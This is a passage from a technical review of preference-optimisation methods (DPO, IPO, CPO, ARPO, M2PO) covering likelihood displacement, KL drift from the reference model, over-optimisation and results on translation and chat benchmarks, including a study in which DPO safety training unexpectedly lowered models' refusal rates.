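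In a simplified example, each output vector is a single number on a scale from refusal to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, towards agreement. A move of one unit increases the margin of "No" over "Never" by 0.5, as intended, but it lowers the logit of "Never" by 1.5 and that of "No" by 1, while raising that of "Yes" by 1.

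Real output vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes them as well, which tends to push y_w up. Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token responses, the downward pressure on y_w grows with

⟨W_w, W_l⟩ + Σ π(z|x) × ⟨W_z, W_w − W_l⟩

where W is a token's output vector, the angle brackets mean an inner product, and the sum runs over all other tokens z. The first part measures how similar the two responses are. The rest measures how far tokens that are already likely benefit from the same update. If the hidden vector cannot change during training, they prove that y_w never becomes less likely.

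They tested the prediction on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. After brief SFT on the preferred token, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the largest average fall during training for some of the token pairs.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
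|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Sure" variants, "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The third row is harmless, since the model only changed the capitalisation or spacing of its answer. In the other rows, some probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues report similar results with IPO, and with base models without SFT. Below its target, IPO pushes in the same direction as DPO.

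In theory, whether a longer preferred response becomes less likely depends on the hidden vectors along the whole text. Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors for each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. They sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models with DPO on subsets of 512. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell more in subsets with higher scores and rose in subsets with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall, so two responses can share few words and still cause displacement.

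### Models that learned to refuse less

Displacement did the most damage in a test of safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from the model and marked a refusal as better than an answer. If both responses were refusals or both were answers, they used a reward model to rank them.

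After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the preference pair were refusals. When DPO lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, it also lowered the probability of the preferred one, which left more probability for harmful answers.

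Adding an SFT term to DPO prevented the fall in refusals, though removing the most similar pairs raised refusal rates further. CPO has such a term built in, and its gradient shows how much protection this gives. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x). In a small training step on one pair, the log-probability of y_w changes in proportion to

- DPO, and IPO below its target: |g_w|² − g_w · g_l
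- CPO: (1 + w) |g_w|² − w × g_w · g_l, where w is below β

Under DPO, the preferred response becomes less likely as soon as g_w · g_l exceeds |g_w|². Under CPO with β = 0.1, the product has to exceed 11 |g_w|², which is possible only if the norm of g_l is more than 11 times that of g_w. That could happen if the dispreferred response is much longer, or if the policy already gives y_w a probability near 1 and g_w has almost vanished. Training on other pairs can also lower the probability of y_w. CPO still protects against this failure much better than DPO or IPO does, but it protects only the preferred responses in the data, and a model can keep those likely while it changes in other ways.

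### When a falling likelihood accompanies improvement

Rafailov and colleagues argue that it is often normal for the likelihood of preferred responses to fall. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference on these responses before preference training, so the responses resemble samples from the reference. The average of log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) over preferred responses is then approximately −KL(reference, policy). This starts at zero and must fall if the policy changes.

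For example, suppose the preferred responses to a prompt come in two equally common kinds, and the reference model gives each half the time. After training, the policy gives the better kind 90% of the time and the other kind 10%. The average log-ratio is now ½ ln(0.9/0.5) + ½ ln(0.1/0.5) = −0.51, so the average log-likelihood of the preferred responses has fallen even though the policy has improved.

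In summarisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates rose at first as the likelihood of held-out preferred responses fell, then dropped once it had fallen further. They conclude that some fall is necessary for improvement, but their evidence shows only that the fall and the improvement occurred together in standard training. The approximation also suits held-out responses better than training pairs, because a model can raise the probability of training pairs by memorising them.

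Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where a prompt has many good answers. In mathematics, where few responses are correct, almost any displacement is harmful. Their refusal experiments show that it can also be harmful when many good responses exist.

The two positions are compatible because a fall in preferred likelihood measures how far the policy has moved, not whether it has improved. When Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, the forward KL from its starting distribution was at least 3.4 nats, although most of the probability may have gone to another spelling of the same word. Judging whether such a change is harmful requires looking at what the model now writes.

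CPO's likelihood term opposes any fall in the likelihood of preferred responses, whether the fall is harmful or useful. In the example with two kinds of preferred response, this term is smallest when the policy gives each kind half the time, so it opposes the shift to 90%. The preference term can outweigh the likelihood term here only if the dataset also contains comparisons between the two kinds, and the preference term is weak at β = 0.1.

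## How far trained models move from the reference: the measurements

In summarisation experiments, IPO generally left models closer to the reference than DPO did at the same β. Most of that advantage disappeared when β was tuned separately for each loss, because both then reached similar quality at a similar KL. For CPO, a literature search found only indirect evidence of drift and no direct measurement of KL from the starting model.

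The reverse KL is a sum over too many responses to compute exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

### DPO, IPO and SLiC on Pythia models

The main drift measurements come from the same over-optimisation study as the 27-sequence test. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained the models for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model won.

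For all three losses, the summaries' win rates rose and then fell as KL from the reference increased. The same thing happened within single runs. With weak regularisation, the 6.9B models did best after about a quarter of the epoch, then got worse while the KL kept rising. That is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

Smaller models drifted more. At the same settings, the 1B model reached a much higher KL divergence from the reference than the larger models and started to over-optimise almost immediately.

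IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO or SLiC with the same β, and it over-optimised less, with little or no over-optimisation at 6.9B. DPO and SLiC performed similarly, even though SLiC's hinge loss stops widening a margin at 1/β, the same value this version of IPO targets. A finite threshold alone therefore doesn't seem to explain IPO's lower KL. IPO also pushes margins back down when they overshoot, which may matter more.

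Another test on Gemma 2 2B with dialogue data showed similar over-optimisation for DPO and SLiC but did not include IPO. The evidence for IPO's advantage in this study therefore comes from one model family and one task.

The curves follow a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to ordinary RLHF in 2023. If d is the square root of the KL, and a and b are fitted constants, then

gain in quality = d × ( a − b log d )

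The gain is largest when log d = a/b − 1. It falls back to zero when d is e times as large, where the KL is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the data do not clearly favor the formula over that curve.

A developer could not have found the peak from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs with a positive margin was clearly related to the win rate. Finding the best checkpoint therefore requires judging the model's outputs.

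Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well a response's length predicts its log-ratio of policy to reference. Length explained more of the log-ratio in the 1B model than in the larger ones, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length. A low KL therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has learned what the raters cared about.

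### A better trade-off or a stricter default

Comparing the losses at equal β favours IPO. The Pythia study and Tang and colleagues both write IPO with a target margin of 1/β, while DPO initially behaves like IPO with a target of 2/β. At β = 0.1, the target is 10 for IPO and 20 for DPO. IPO is therefore about twice as strict from the first step, before DPO's tendency to keep widening margins has any effect.

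A fairer test compares quality at equal KL, because quality declines at high KL and a run that stays at low KL never reaches that decline. IPO may have done well at 6.9B because its drift harmed quality less, or because it drifted less.

Tang and colleagues compared six losses in a controlled experiment, including those of DPO, IPO and SLiC. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model to judge summaries, relabelled the preference data with it, and treated its judgements as the truth. They then trained much smaller policies for 20,000 steps at a range of β values. Every 2,000 steps, they used the judge to compare the policy's summaries with those of a fixed, strong policy.

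All six losses produced similar hump-shaped curves, with peaks at similar win rates and KL. The β that produced the peak differed, at about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. At large β, the squared loss gave a lower median KL than DPO's logistic loss, with the hinge loss in between. At small β, the losses hardly differed.

A second test used the original human labels for training and another language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The losses again had similar peaks, but β values between 0.1 and 1 worked best for almost all of them. The best β can therefore change about tenfold on the same task when the labels and the judge change.

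The two studies suggest that IPO is a stricter default but does not offer a better trade-off between quality and drift. This is less certain for large models, because the controlled comparison used small policies and IPO's clearest advantage in the Pythia study came at the largest model size. A stricter default is still useful to a developer who cannot try many values of β, but it offers little protection if β is very small, because the target margin is then very large.

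The controlled experiments also show why KL is hard to control through margins, which do not determine it. The penalty, measured as the average of ½h² on the dataset's pairs, correlated well with the KL, but it ranged from about 0.03 to 3 while the KL ranged from about 0.3 to 30. Tang and colleagues describe the KL as varying far more. Both grew about a hundredfold, but the KL was roughly ten times as large, so a small absolute change in the penalty can accompany a much larger change in the KL.

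### Newer measurements

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) also finds little difference between DPO and IPO after tuning. The paper tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight losses. On the Reddit summarisation task, with Llama 3.2 3B, the best DPO run won 91.2% of comparisons and the best IPO run won 91.4%, a difference of one summary across 500 test posts.

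In a plot of quality against KL for Llama 3.1 8B trained on general instructions, losses that depend only on the difference between two responses, such as DPO and IPO, reached higher quality than losses that score each response separately, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Comparing responses seems to matter more than the choice between DPO's loss shape and IPO's.

These base models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current models. In their 2026 experiments, Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane used the newer Qwen3-8B but tracked margins rather than KL.

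### The best regularisation strength for DPO

How much drift is desirable also depends on the model. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO on UltraFeedback at five values of β. The table gives the models' length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own.

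| β | Mistral 7B | Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate output |

The best values of β, 0.01 and 0.02, are five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that the developers of two well-known DPO models used. But the best setting is close to values that fail. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 lowered Tulu 2's score from its best to below its starting point, and halving it again made the model's output degenerate.

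The study measured changes in individual tokens rather than the KL of whole responses, which it describes as hard to estimate because the estimates vary so much. As β fell, a small group of tokens changed probability far more than the rest. Among the common tokens, the one that ends a response lost the most probability, and responses generally became longer. Some tokens' log-probabilities fell by about 10 on average, which divides the probability by about 22,000. A penalty on whole responses does not prevent such large changes to single tokens.

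The best β also depends on the reference. When Liu and colleagues replaced the usual reference with a stronger model from the same family, the best β rose to 1 for both models. In that setup the policy and its reference start as different models, so a large β pulls the policy towards the reference instead of keeping it near its starting point.

Across these studies, the best β for DPO ranges from 0.01 to about 10, so a value that worked in one experiment is a poor guide to how far another model will or should move.

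### How the KL budget should grow with the data

Another approach is to choose the amount of drift directly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large a KL budget a given number of comparisons can support.

They use a simplified model in which the true reward of each response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The policy may use M comparisons and move at most K nats from a reference that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain in reward is then at most

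σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The smaller of two limits applies:

1. **The KL budget.** For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
2. **The data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The policy has no information about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of N draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and the extra 1 in the formula covers prompts for which no compared response is suitable.

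Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of this bound. They conclude that K should grow with log(pM), so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more nats of drift. For the 92,000 pairs in the Pythia study, the two limits meet at 12.1 nats if p = 1 and at 7.5 nats if p = 0.01. Since p is hard to measure, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing the first one. The bound shows only that drift beyond this point cannot raise the maximum gain, not that quality will fall.

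For IPO, this would mean lowering τ slowly as the dataset grows. If the reference model generated the dataset's responses, the optimum of the IPO objective stays within 1/(2τ) nats of the reference. Raising that limit from 7.5 to 9.8 nats for a dataset ten times as large requires lowering τ from 0.067 to 0.051. A real IPO run can end far from this optimum, so the calculation gives only a starting point for tuning.

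To test the theory, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each prompt, a small reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 responses from a fixed language model. With the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for a curve in log M and 80.3% for a curve in √M. This shows that returns diminish quickly, but it barely separates the two logarithmic forms. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer with the larger reward models.

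These experiments measured how the peak gain grows with the data, which supports the rule for K only indirectly. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training one with DPO, IPO or CPO, so whether the rule holds for these losses is an open question.

### Indirect signs of drift under CPO

Xu and colleagues do not report the KL between their CPO models and the ALMA models they started from. Other researchers could estimate it from sampled translations.

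The best available sign is the change in BLEU. The table gives the full averages over five languages.

| Model and direction | Start | SFT on preferred translations | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, from English | 31.87 | 30.90 | 30.87 | 27.03 |
| 13B, into English | 35.82 | 36.53 | 35.28 | 35.45 |
| 7B, from English | 29.78 | 29.45 | 28.68 | 25.41 |
| 7B, into English | 34.31 | 35.16 | 33.77 | 34.59 |

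BLEU compares a model's output with a human translation, not with the starting model's output. A large change in BLEU shows that the translations have changed, but they can also change when BLEU barely moves, because the model may lose some phrases that match the human translation and gain others.

With CPO, the 13B model's average BLEU for translation into English fell by only 0.37 points. BLEU fell for four languages, the largest drop being 2.2 points for Chinese, but a rise of about 2.7 points for Icelandic partly offset this. For translation from English, BLEU fell for all five languages, by 3.8 to 6.1 points.

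The average drop in BLEU for translation from English, 4.84 points, is large. According to a calibration that Xu and colleagues reproduce, when two systems differ by 3.35 BLEU points, human judges prefer the higher-scoring one roughly 85% of the time. But quality scores that do not use the human translation rose, so the drop probably reflects a change in wording more than a loss of quality.

SFT on the same translations lowered BLEU by less than 1 point, so imitating them explains little of the fall under CPO. Most of that fall probably comes from the preference term. DPO, which has a preference term but keeps the reference model, also lowered BLEU by only 1 point. So CPO seems to have moved the 13B model further than DPO did when translating from English, though BLEU doesn't measure the distance in nats.

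An experiment with part of CPO's loss suggests that dropping the reference can make a model's responses longer. In their study of reference policies, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with CPO's preference term alone, which doesn't use a reference. At β = 100, the best value they found, the model's responses were 3.6 times as long as before training, compared with 1.8 times for DPO at its best β. CPO's likelihood term, which they left out, might have prevented some of this change.

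Gorbatovski and colleagues measured the KL for ORPO, which also has no reference model, after moving its likelihood term into a separate SFT stage. Its KL did not start near zero at high β, which they attribute to the lack of an explicit constraint towards the reference. This fits the two-response example, where a larger β moved CPO towards an even split between the responses rather than back to the starting model.

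## Output quality against DPO in translation, chat and reasoning

CPO gave clearly better translations than DPO in its original experiment, mainly because of its likelihood term. Its lead was smaller when other researchers used different data. In chat, DPO has usually scored higher than both IPO and CPO. Whether IPO or CPO comes second depends on the base model, the judge and whether the score corrects for length.

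### The ALMA translation experiment

Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on human translations. It translates in both directions between English and five languages: German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. They built about 20,000 preference pairs from 2,009 sentences per direction and added about 2,000 human comparisons, which made almost no difference to the results. CPO training updated 12 million added parameters, and they named the resulting model ALMA-13B-R.

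Xu and colleagues used two scoring models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, to pick the best and worst of three candidate translations. Both models rate a translation against the source sentence, without needing a human translation. The same two models were used to evaluate the results, which the table gives as averages over the five languages.

| Model | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
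|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B-LoRA (start) | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 84.74 | 93.53 | 82.42 | 89.05 |
| CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |

When two systems differ by 1.24 points on either score, human judges agree with the ranking about 80% of the time. CPO improved on the starting model by more than that on both scores when translating from English (3.08 and 1.29 points) and on XCOMET when translating into English (2.37). DPO lowered all four averages, but by less than 0.6 points each. The order was the same for a 7-billion-parameter ALMA model translating from English, which scored 83.34 on KIWI-XXL after CPO, 80.38 after SFT and 80.01 after DPO.

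Training on either the likelihood term or the preference term alone scored lower than training on the full CPO loss. The SFT row of the table shows the result for the likelihood term alone.

Adding the likelihood term to DPO closed 73% of the KIWI-XXL gap between DPO and CPO for translation from English, and 99% for translation into English. The remaining 1-point gap from English may mean that the reference model still constrained the policy. It may also depend on β, which Xu and colleagues left at its default.

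With the scrambled dispreferred translations mentioned earlier, CPO's KIWI-XXL score for translation from English was 83.13, only 0.47 points above the starting model. Without the scrambling, the gain was 3.08 points.

### When the same models choose the data and judge the result

KIWI-XXL and XCOMET were used both to choose the training pairs and to score the trained model. If these metrics overrate some kind of translation, CPO could train the model to produce it, which would raise the scores without improving the translations.

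Xu and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the preference data with only one of the two scoring models. Training on data chosen by XCOMET alone still raised the KIWI-XXL score from 82.66 to 85.43 in translation from English, and training on data chosen by KIWI-XXL alone raised the XCOMET score from 92.76 to 93.97. But the two models belong to the same family and are likely to share some errors. A better check is BLEURT, a neural score from outside that family that compares the output with a human translation. It rose from 75.02 to 76.04 in translation from English and from 73.96 to 74.79 in translation into English.

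They also argue that it must be hard to raise these scores without improving the translations, because SFT and DPO on the same data lowered the scores for translations from English. This argument is weak because, judging by BLEU, SFT and DPO changed the model much less than CPO did, which left less room for exploiting the scoring models' errors.

Human ratings are the most direct evidence. Four bilingual speakers each rated English translations of 100 Chinese sentences by the starting model and ALMA-13B-R, without knowing which model had produced which translation. On a scale from 0 to 6, the starting model averaged 4.86 and ALMA-13B-R averaged 5.16. The raters preferred ALMA-13B-R's translation for 37.5% of the sentences and the starting model's for 22.2%, with ties on the rest. With 400 sentences, that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

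CPO therefore improved translation from Chinese into English, but of the directions into English, this one also had by far the largest KIWI-XXL gain, 2.76 points against at most 0.78 for the others. The raters did not evaluate the DPO or SFT models, or any translations out of English, where the scores rose most on average and BLEU fell most.

The finished model, ALMA-13B-R, did less well in a second human study. In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) asked one professional linguist per language pair to rate five systems on 200 sentences, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Chinese into English, ALMA-13B-R came last with 66.0, while GPT-4 scored 79.1 and Google Translate 79.9. For English into German, it came fourth with 85.0, but the differences between the systems were not significant.

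Yet on MetricX, another neural score, ALMA-13B-R had the best average of all the systems for translation out of English, ahead of GPT-4 and Google Translate. The linguists did not rate the starting ALMA model, so their ratings do not show whether CPO improved it. But the ratings cast doubt on the claim by Xu and colleagues, based on automatic scores, that ALMA-13B-R matches or exceeds GPT-4.

### How much the result depends on the candidate translations

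*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* repeats the ALMA experiment with the same training settings but varies the source of the candidate translations. It also reports chrF, which measures how closely a translation's short character sequences match those of a human translation. With pairs chosen by XCOMET score, CPO raised the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English from 81.17 to 83.60 but lowered chrF from 49.49 to 47.69. SFT on the same preferred translations raised both, to 81.67 and 50.28.

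Removing the human translations from the candidates solved the chrF problem by raising chrF to 50.67. But KIWI-XXL then reached only 81.97, which eliminated two thirds of CPO's gain on that score. Much of the gain seems to have come from the same changes that moved the wording away from human translations.

The results were much worse when the human translation was always the preferred one. In translation from English, CPO then lowered chrF to 39.81 and XCOMET from 91.91 to 86.97. Although the model was trained to prefer human translations, its output became less like them. SFT on the same translations raised both scores slightly, so the preference term must have caused the drop. When every preferred translation is human, the easiest way to widen the margin may be to exaggerate whatever distinguishes human from machine text, whether or not it affects quality.

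Building the preference pairs only from the starting model's own translations is safer than using translations from several outside systems. When the study did this, sampling 50 candidates per sentence, the results were comparable and the different scores agreed better with each other.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared CPO with several versions of DPO on new data. They trained TowerInstruct-7B, another translation model, on 18,000 preference pairs in 18 translation directions, with candidate translations from six systems. The table gives results on a 2023 test set. COMET is a neural score that uses a human translation as a reference.

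| Training | From English, COMET | From English, chrF | Into English, COMET | Into English, chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.32 | 52.25 | 82.77 | 58.87 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 84.26 | 53.29 | 82.79 | 59.30 |
| DPO alone | 84.64 | 49.90 | 83.05 | 58.34 |
| SFT, then DPO | 84.85 | 53.27 | 83.18 | 59.86 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 84.99 | 52.42 | 83.16 | 59.43 |
| CPO | 85.05 | 52.95 | 83.14 | 59.62 |

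The last three rows differ by at most 0.2 COMET points. DPO did well as long as the model also trained on the preferred translations, either beforehand or at the same time. Without that training, DPO lowered the probability of both translations in a pair. CPO's advantage here is convenience, since it reaches the same quality in one training stage and without a reference model.

These results also qualify the earlier evidence on drift by showing that the CPO loss does not always reduce overlap with human translations. In the ALMA experiment, overlap fell much more under CPO than under DPO. Here, in translation from English, it fell only under DPO and rose slightly under CPO.

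When Agrawal and colleagues trained TowerInstruct-7B with CPO on 14,000 of the ALMA pairs, its chrF score for translation from English fell to 49.87 and its translations became much longer. GPT-4 wrote about 45% of the preferred translations in that dataset, and the preferred translations are longer on average than the rejected ones. The model may have learned GPT-4's style along with its accuracy.

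### Adaptive Rejection Preference Optimization

In their later paper on the translation model X-ALMA, Xu and colleagues replaced CPO with Adaptive Rejection Preference Optimization (ARPO), the remedy for over-rejection described earlier. The factor that weakens the dispreferred term is a in these formulas:

L_ARPO = − average over pairs of log σ( β [ log π(y_w|x) − a × log π(y_l|x) ] )

a = min( e^(kz) − 1, 1 )

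Here z is the absolute difference between the two translations' average log-probabilities per token, and k is a positive setting. Once kz reaches 0.69, a is 1 and the formula becomes CPO's preference loss.

Suppose both translations have 20 tokens, with log-probabilities of −20 for y_w and −22 for y_l. With β = 0.1, CPO's preference term pushes y_w up and y_l down, each with a weight of 0.045. With k = 1, z is 0.1 and a is 0.105. If we treat a as fixed during the update, the preference term's weight on y_l falls to 0.009, a fifth of its CPO value, and its weight on y_w rises to 0.085.

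Xu and colleagues give another reason for the change. They argue that when two translations are very similar, the difference in their log-probabilities is close to zero and the loss is nearly constant, which makes it hard to train the model to tell them apart. This is not quite right, because a pair with zero margin still gets half the maximum gradient weight. Their point about the data is more convincing, since with only about 2,000 machine-labelled pairs per translation direction, a model can easily overfit to small differences that are partly noise.

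X-ALMA covers 50 languages and beat the open multilingual models Aya-101 and Aya-23 in every translation direction on COMET-22, a neural metric. That lead cannot be credited to ARPO alone, because X-ALMA also has separate modules for groups of related languages and goes through four earlier training stages. The recovery in BLEU described earlier is better evidence for ARPO because it comes from a direct comparison with CPO.

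Wu, Arase and Nagata (2025), in *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification*, also used ARPO to train open models of 3.8 to 14 billion parameters to simplify English for language learners. As in translation, the two versions in a preference pair often share most of their words. Wu and colleagues chose ARPO because CPO tends to penalise responses only slightly worse than the preferred one, and added the SimPO loss to improve performance. The trained models matched or surpassed GPT-5 on automatic measures of simplification.

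### Better preference data for CPO

Other recent work keeps the CPO loss and changes the data. *M2PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that KIWI-XXL and XCOMET often give high scores to fluent translations that leave out or invent part of the content. The scores were reliable for very good and very bad translations, but not for those that preserved roughly 30% to 80% of the source's meaning.

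M2PO makes three changes:

1. **Scoring.** A language model checks how fully each translation matches the source, and this multiplies the KIWI-XXL score by 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1. During training, the score gradually gives more weight to the policy's own average log-probability, which tracked missing content better than the scoring models did.
2. **Pairing.** Each source sentence has eight candidates. The method pairs the best with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, then applies the CPO loss to all four pairs. Pairs with a larger difference in score get more weight.
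3. **Ranking.** An extra loss term encourages the policy to rank all eight candidates in the right order.

The table gives averages over six translation directions on a 2023 test set. Coverage is a language model's estimate of how much of the source content a translation keeps.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, coverage | Qwen3-4B, XCOMET | GemmaX2-9B, coverage | GemmaX2-9B, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.72 | 85.16 | 96.09 | 87.16 |
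| SFT | 96.76 | 86.20 | 96.81 | 87.79 |
| CPO | 96.94 | 86.57 | 97.13 | 88.59 |
| M2PO | 97.50 | 87.14 | 97.87 | 89.67 |

CPO still beat SFT on these newer models, but only by 0.37 and 0.80 XCOMET points. M2PO improved on CPO by a further 0.57 and 1.08 points. The CPO baseline used only KIWI-XXL to choose its pairs, so the comparison does not separate the effect of better scoring from that of M2PO's other two changes. The earlier circularity also returns in a new form, because a language model judges completeness both in training and in the coverage score.

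Wang and colleagues also tested ALMA-13B-R. Its coverage of 95.13 was the lowest in their comparison, which included both untrained base models. This is consistent with the scoring model rewarding fluency too much, although ALMA-13B-R also has an older base model than most of the other systems.

### DPO, IPO and CPO in chat

Two papers from 2024 trained the same models on the same data with DPO, CPO and IPO. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) used two versions of Mistral 7B. The first was a base model with SFT, trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. The second was Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, trained on pairs of its own responses. A reward model chose each pair by picking the best and worst of five responses. *RainbowPO* used a similar procedure for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a stronger reward model.

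The table gives win rates in percent on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Model and score | Start | DPO | IPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with SFT, length-controlled | 8.4 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 9.8 |
| Mistral 7B with SFT, raw | 6.2 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, length-controlled | 17.1 | 26.8 | 20.3 | 23.8 |
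| Mistral 7B Instruct, raw | 14.7 | 24.9 | 20.3 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, length-controlled | 22.9 | 38.0 | 34.8 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, raw | not given | 37.4 | 34.5 | 34.9 |

All three methods improved every model. DPO had the highest length-controlled rate each time, but the ranking of IPO and CPO depended on the model. CPO did better than IPO on Mistral 7B Instruct, where it also beat DPO on the raw rate. The two Mistral versions differ in both starting model and data, so it is unclear which difference changed the ranking.

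*RainbowPO* gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for the raw rates, more than three times the raw difference between IPO and CPO on Llama 3, so small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better. The results also depend on the judge. When Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 as judge, CPO's length-controlled rate was slightly above IPO's (53.3 against 52.7), and its raw rate was slightly above DPO's (54.8 against 54.0).

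Tuning could also affect how the methods rank. Meng and colleagues describe it as crucial for every method they tested. Both papers introduce a new method, which the researchers may have tuned more carefully than the others, but they had no obvious reason to favour DPO over IPO or CPO.

*RainbowPO* reports separate searches for the best DPO and IPO settings. After three epochs, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 41.9 and IPO had 39.5 when GPT-4 was the judge, but IPO led by 0.35 points when Llama 3 70B was the judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned both methods over a similar range and found almost no difference in summarisation. DPO's lead over IPO in chat is probably real for these models and settings, but small.

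IPO's finite target therefore did not produce better chat answers in these tests, which fits the drift measurements.

### Why CPO does less well in chat than in translation

Response length is one likely cause. Without a reference model, CPO's preference term depends heavily on the lengths of the two answers. Suppose one answer has 400 tokens and the other has 300, each token has a log-probability of −1, and β = 0.1.

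| Which answer raters preferred | Initial m in CPO | Initial weight in CPO | Initial weight in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer one | −100 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The shorter one | 100 | 0.000005 | 0.05 |

At the start of training, CPO's preference term trains the model mostly on pairs in which the longer answer won, and pairs in which it lost have almost no effect. The likelihood term still trains on both kinds of pair. The imbalance is small in translation, where the two answers have similar lengths.

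The measured lengths fit this explanation. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO's answers were on average 8% longer than DPO's, while IPO's were 2% shorter. On Mistral 7B Instruct, CPO's raw win rate was 5 points above its length-controlled rate, which suggests that long answers raised its win rate with the judge.

SimPO also has no reference model, but it divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length. It reached length-controlled win rates of 21.5%, 32.1% and 48.0% on the three models, well above DPO, so the lack of a reference model does not explain CPO's weaker chat results. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the model wrote longer and worse answers. In the *RainbowPO* experiments, adding this division to DPO made answers about 10% shorter and raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3%.

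The likelihood term may be the other cause. *RainbowPO* tests this by adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers to the length-normalised version of DPO. The length-controlled win rate fell from 44.3 to 39.9 with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 61.4 to 60.4 with Llama 3 70B. In translation, the same kind of term accounted for most of CPO's advantage over DPO.

The preference pairs probably explain the difference. Two chat answers usually differ more than two translations of a sentence, so DPO is less likely to lower the probability of both, and the likelihood term that prevents this is less useful. The preferred answers in the *RainbowPO* data also came from the model itself, so imitating them taught it little new, whereas many preferred translations in the ALMA data came from GPT-4 or human translators. No experiment has yet separated these two explanations.

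### Reasoning

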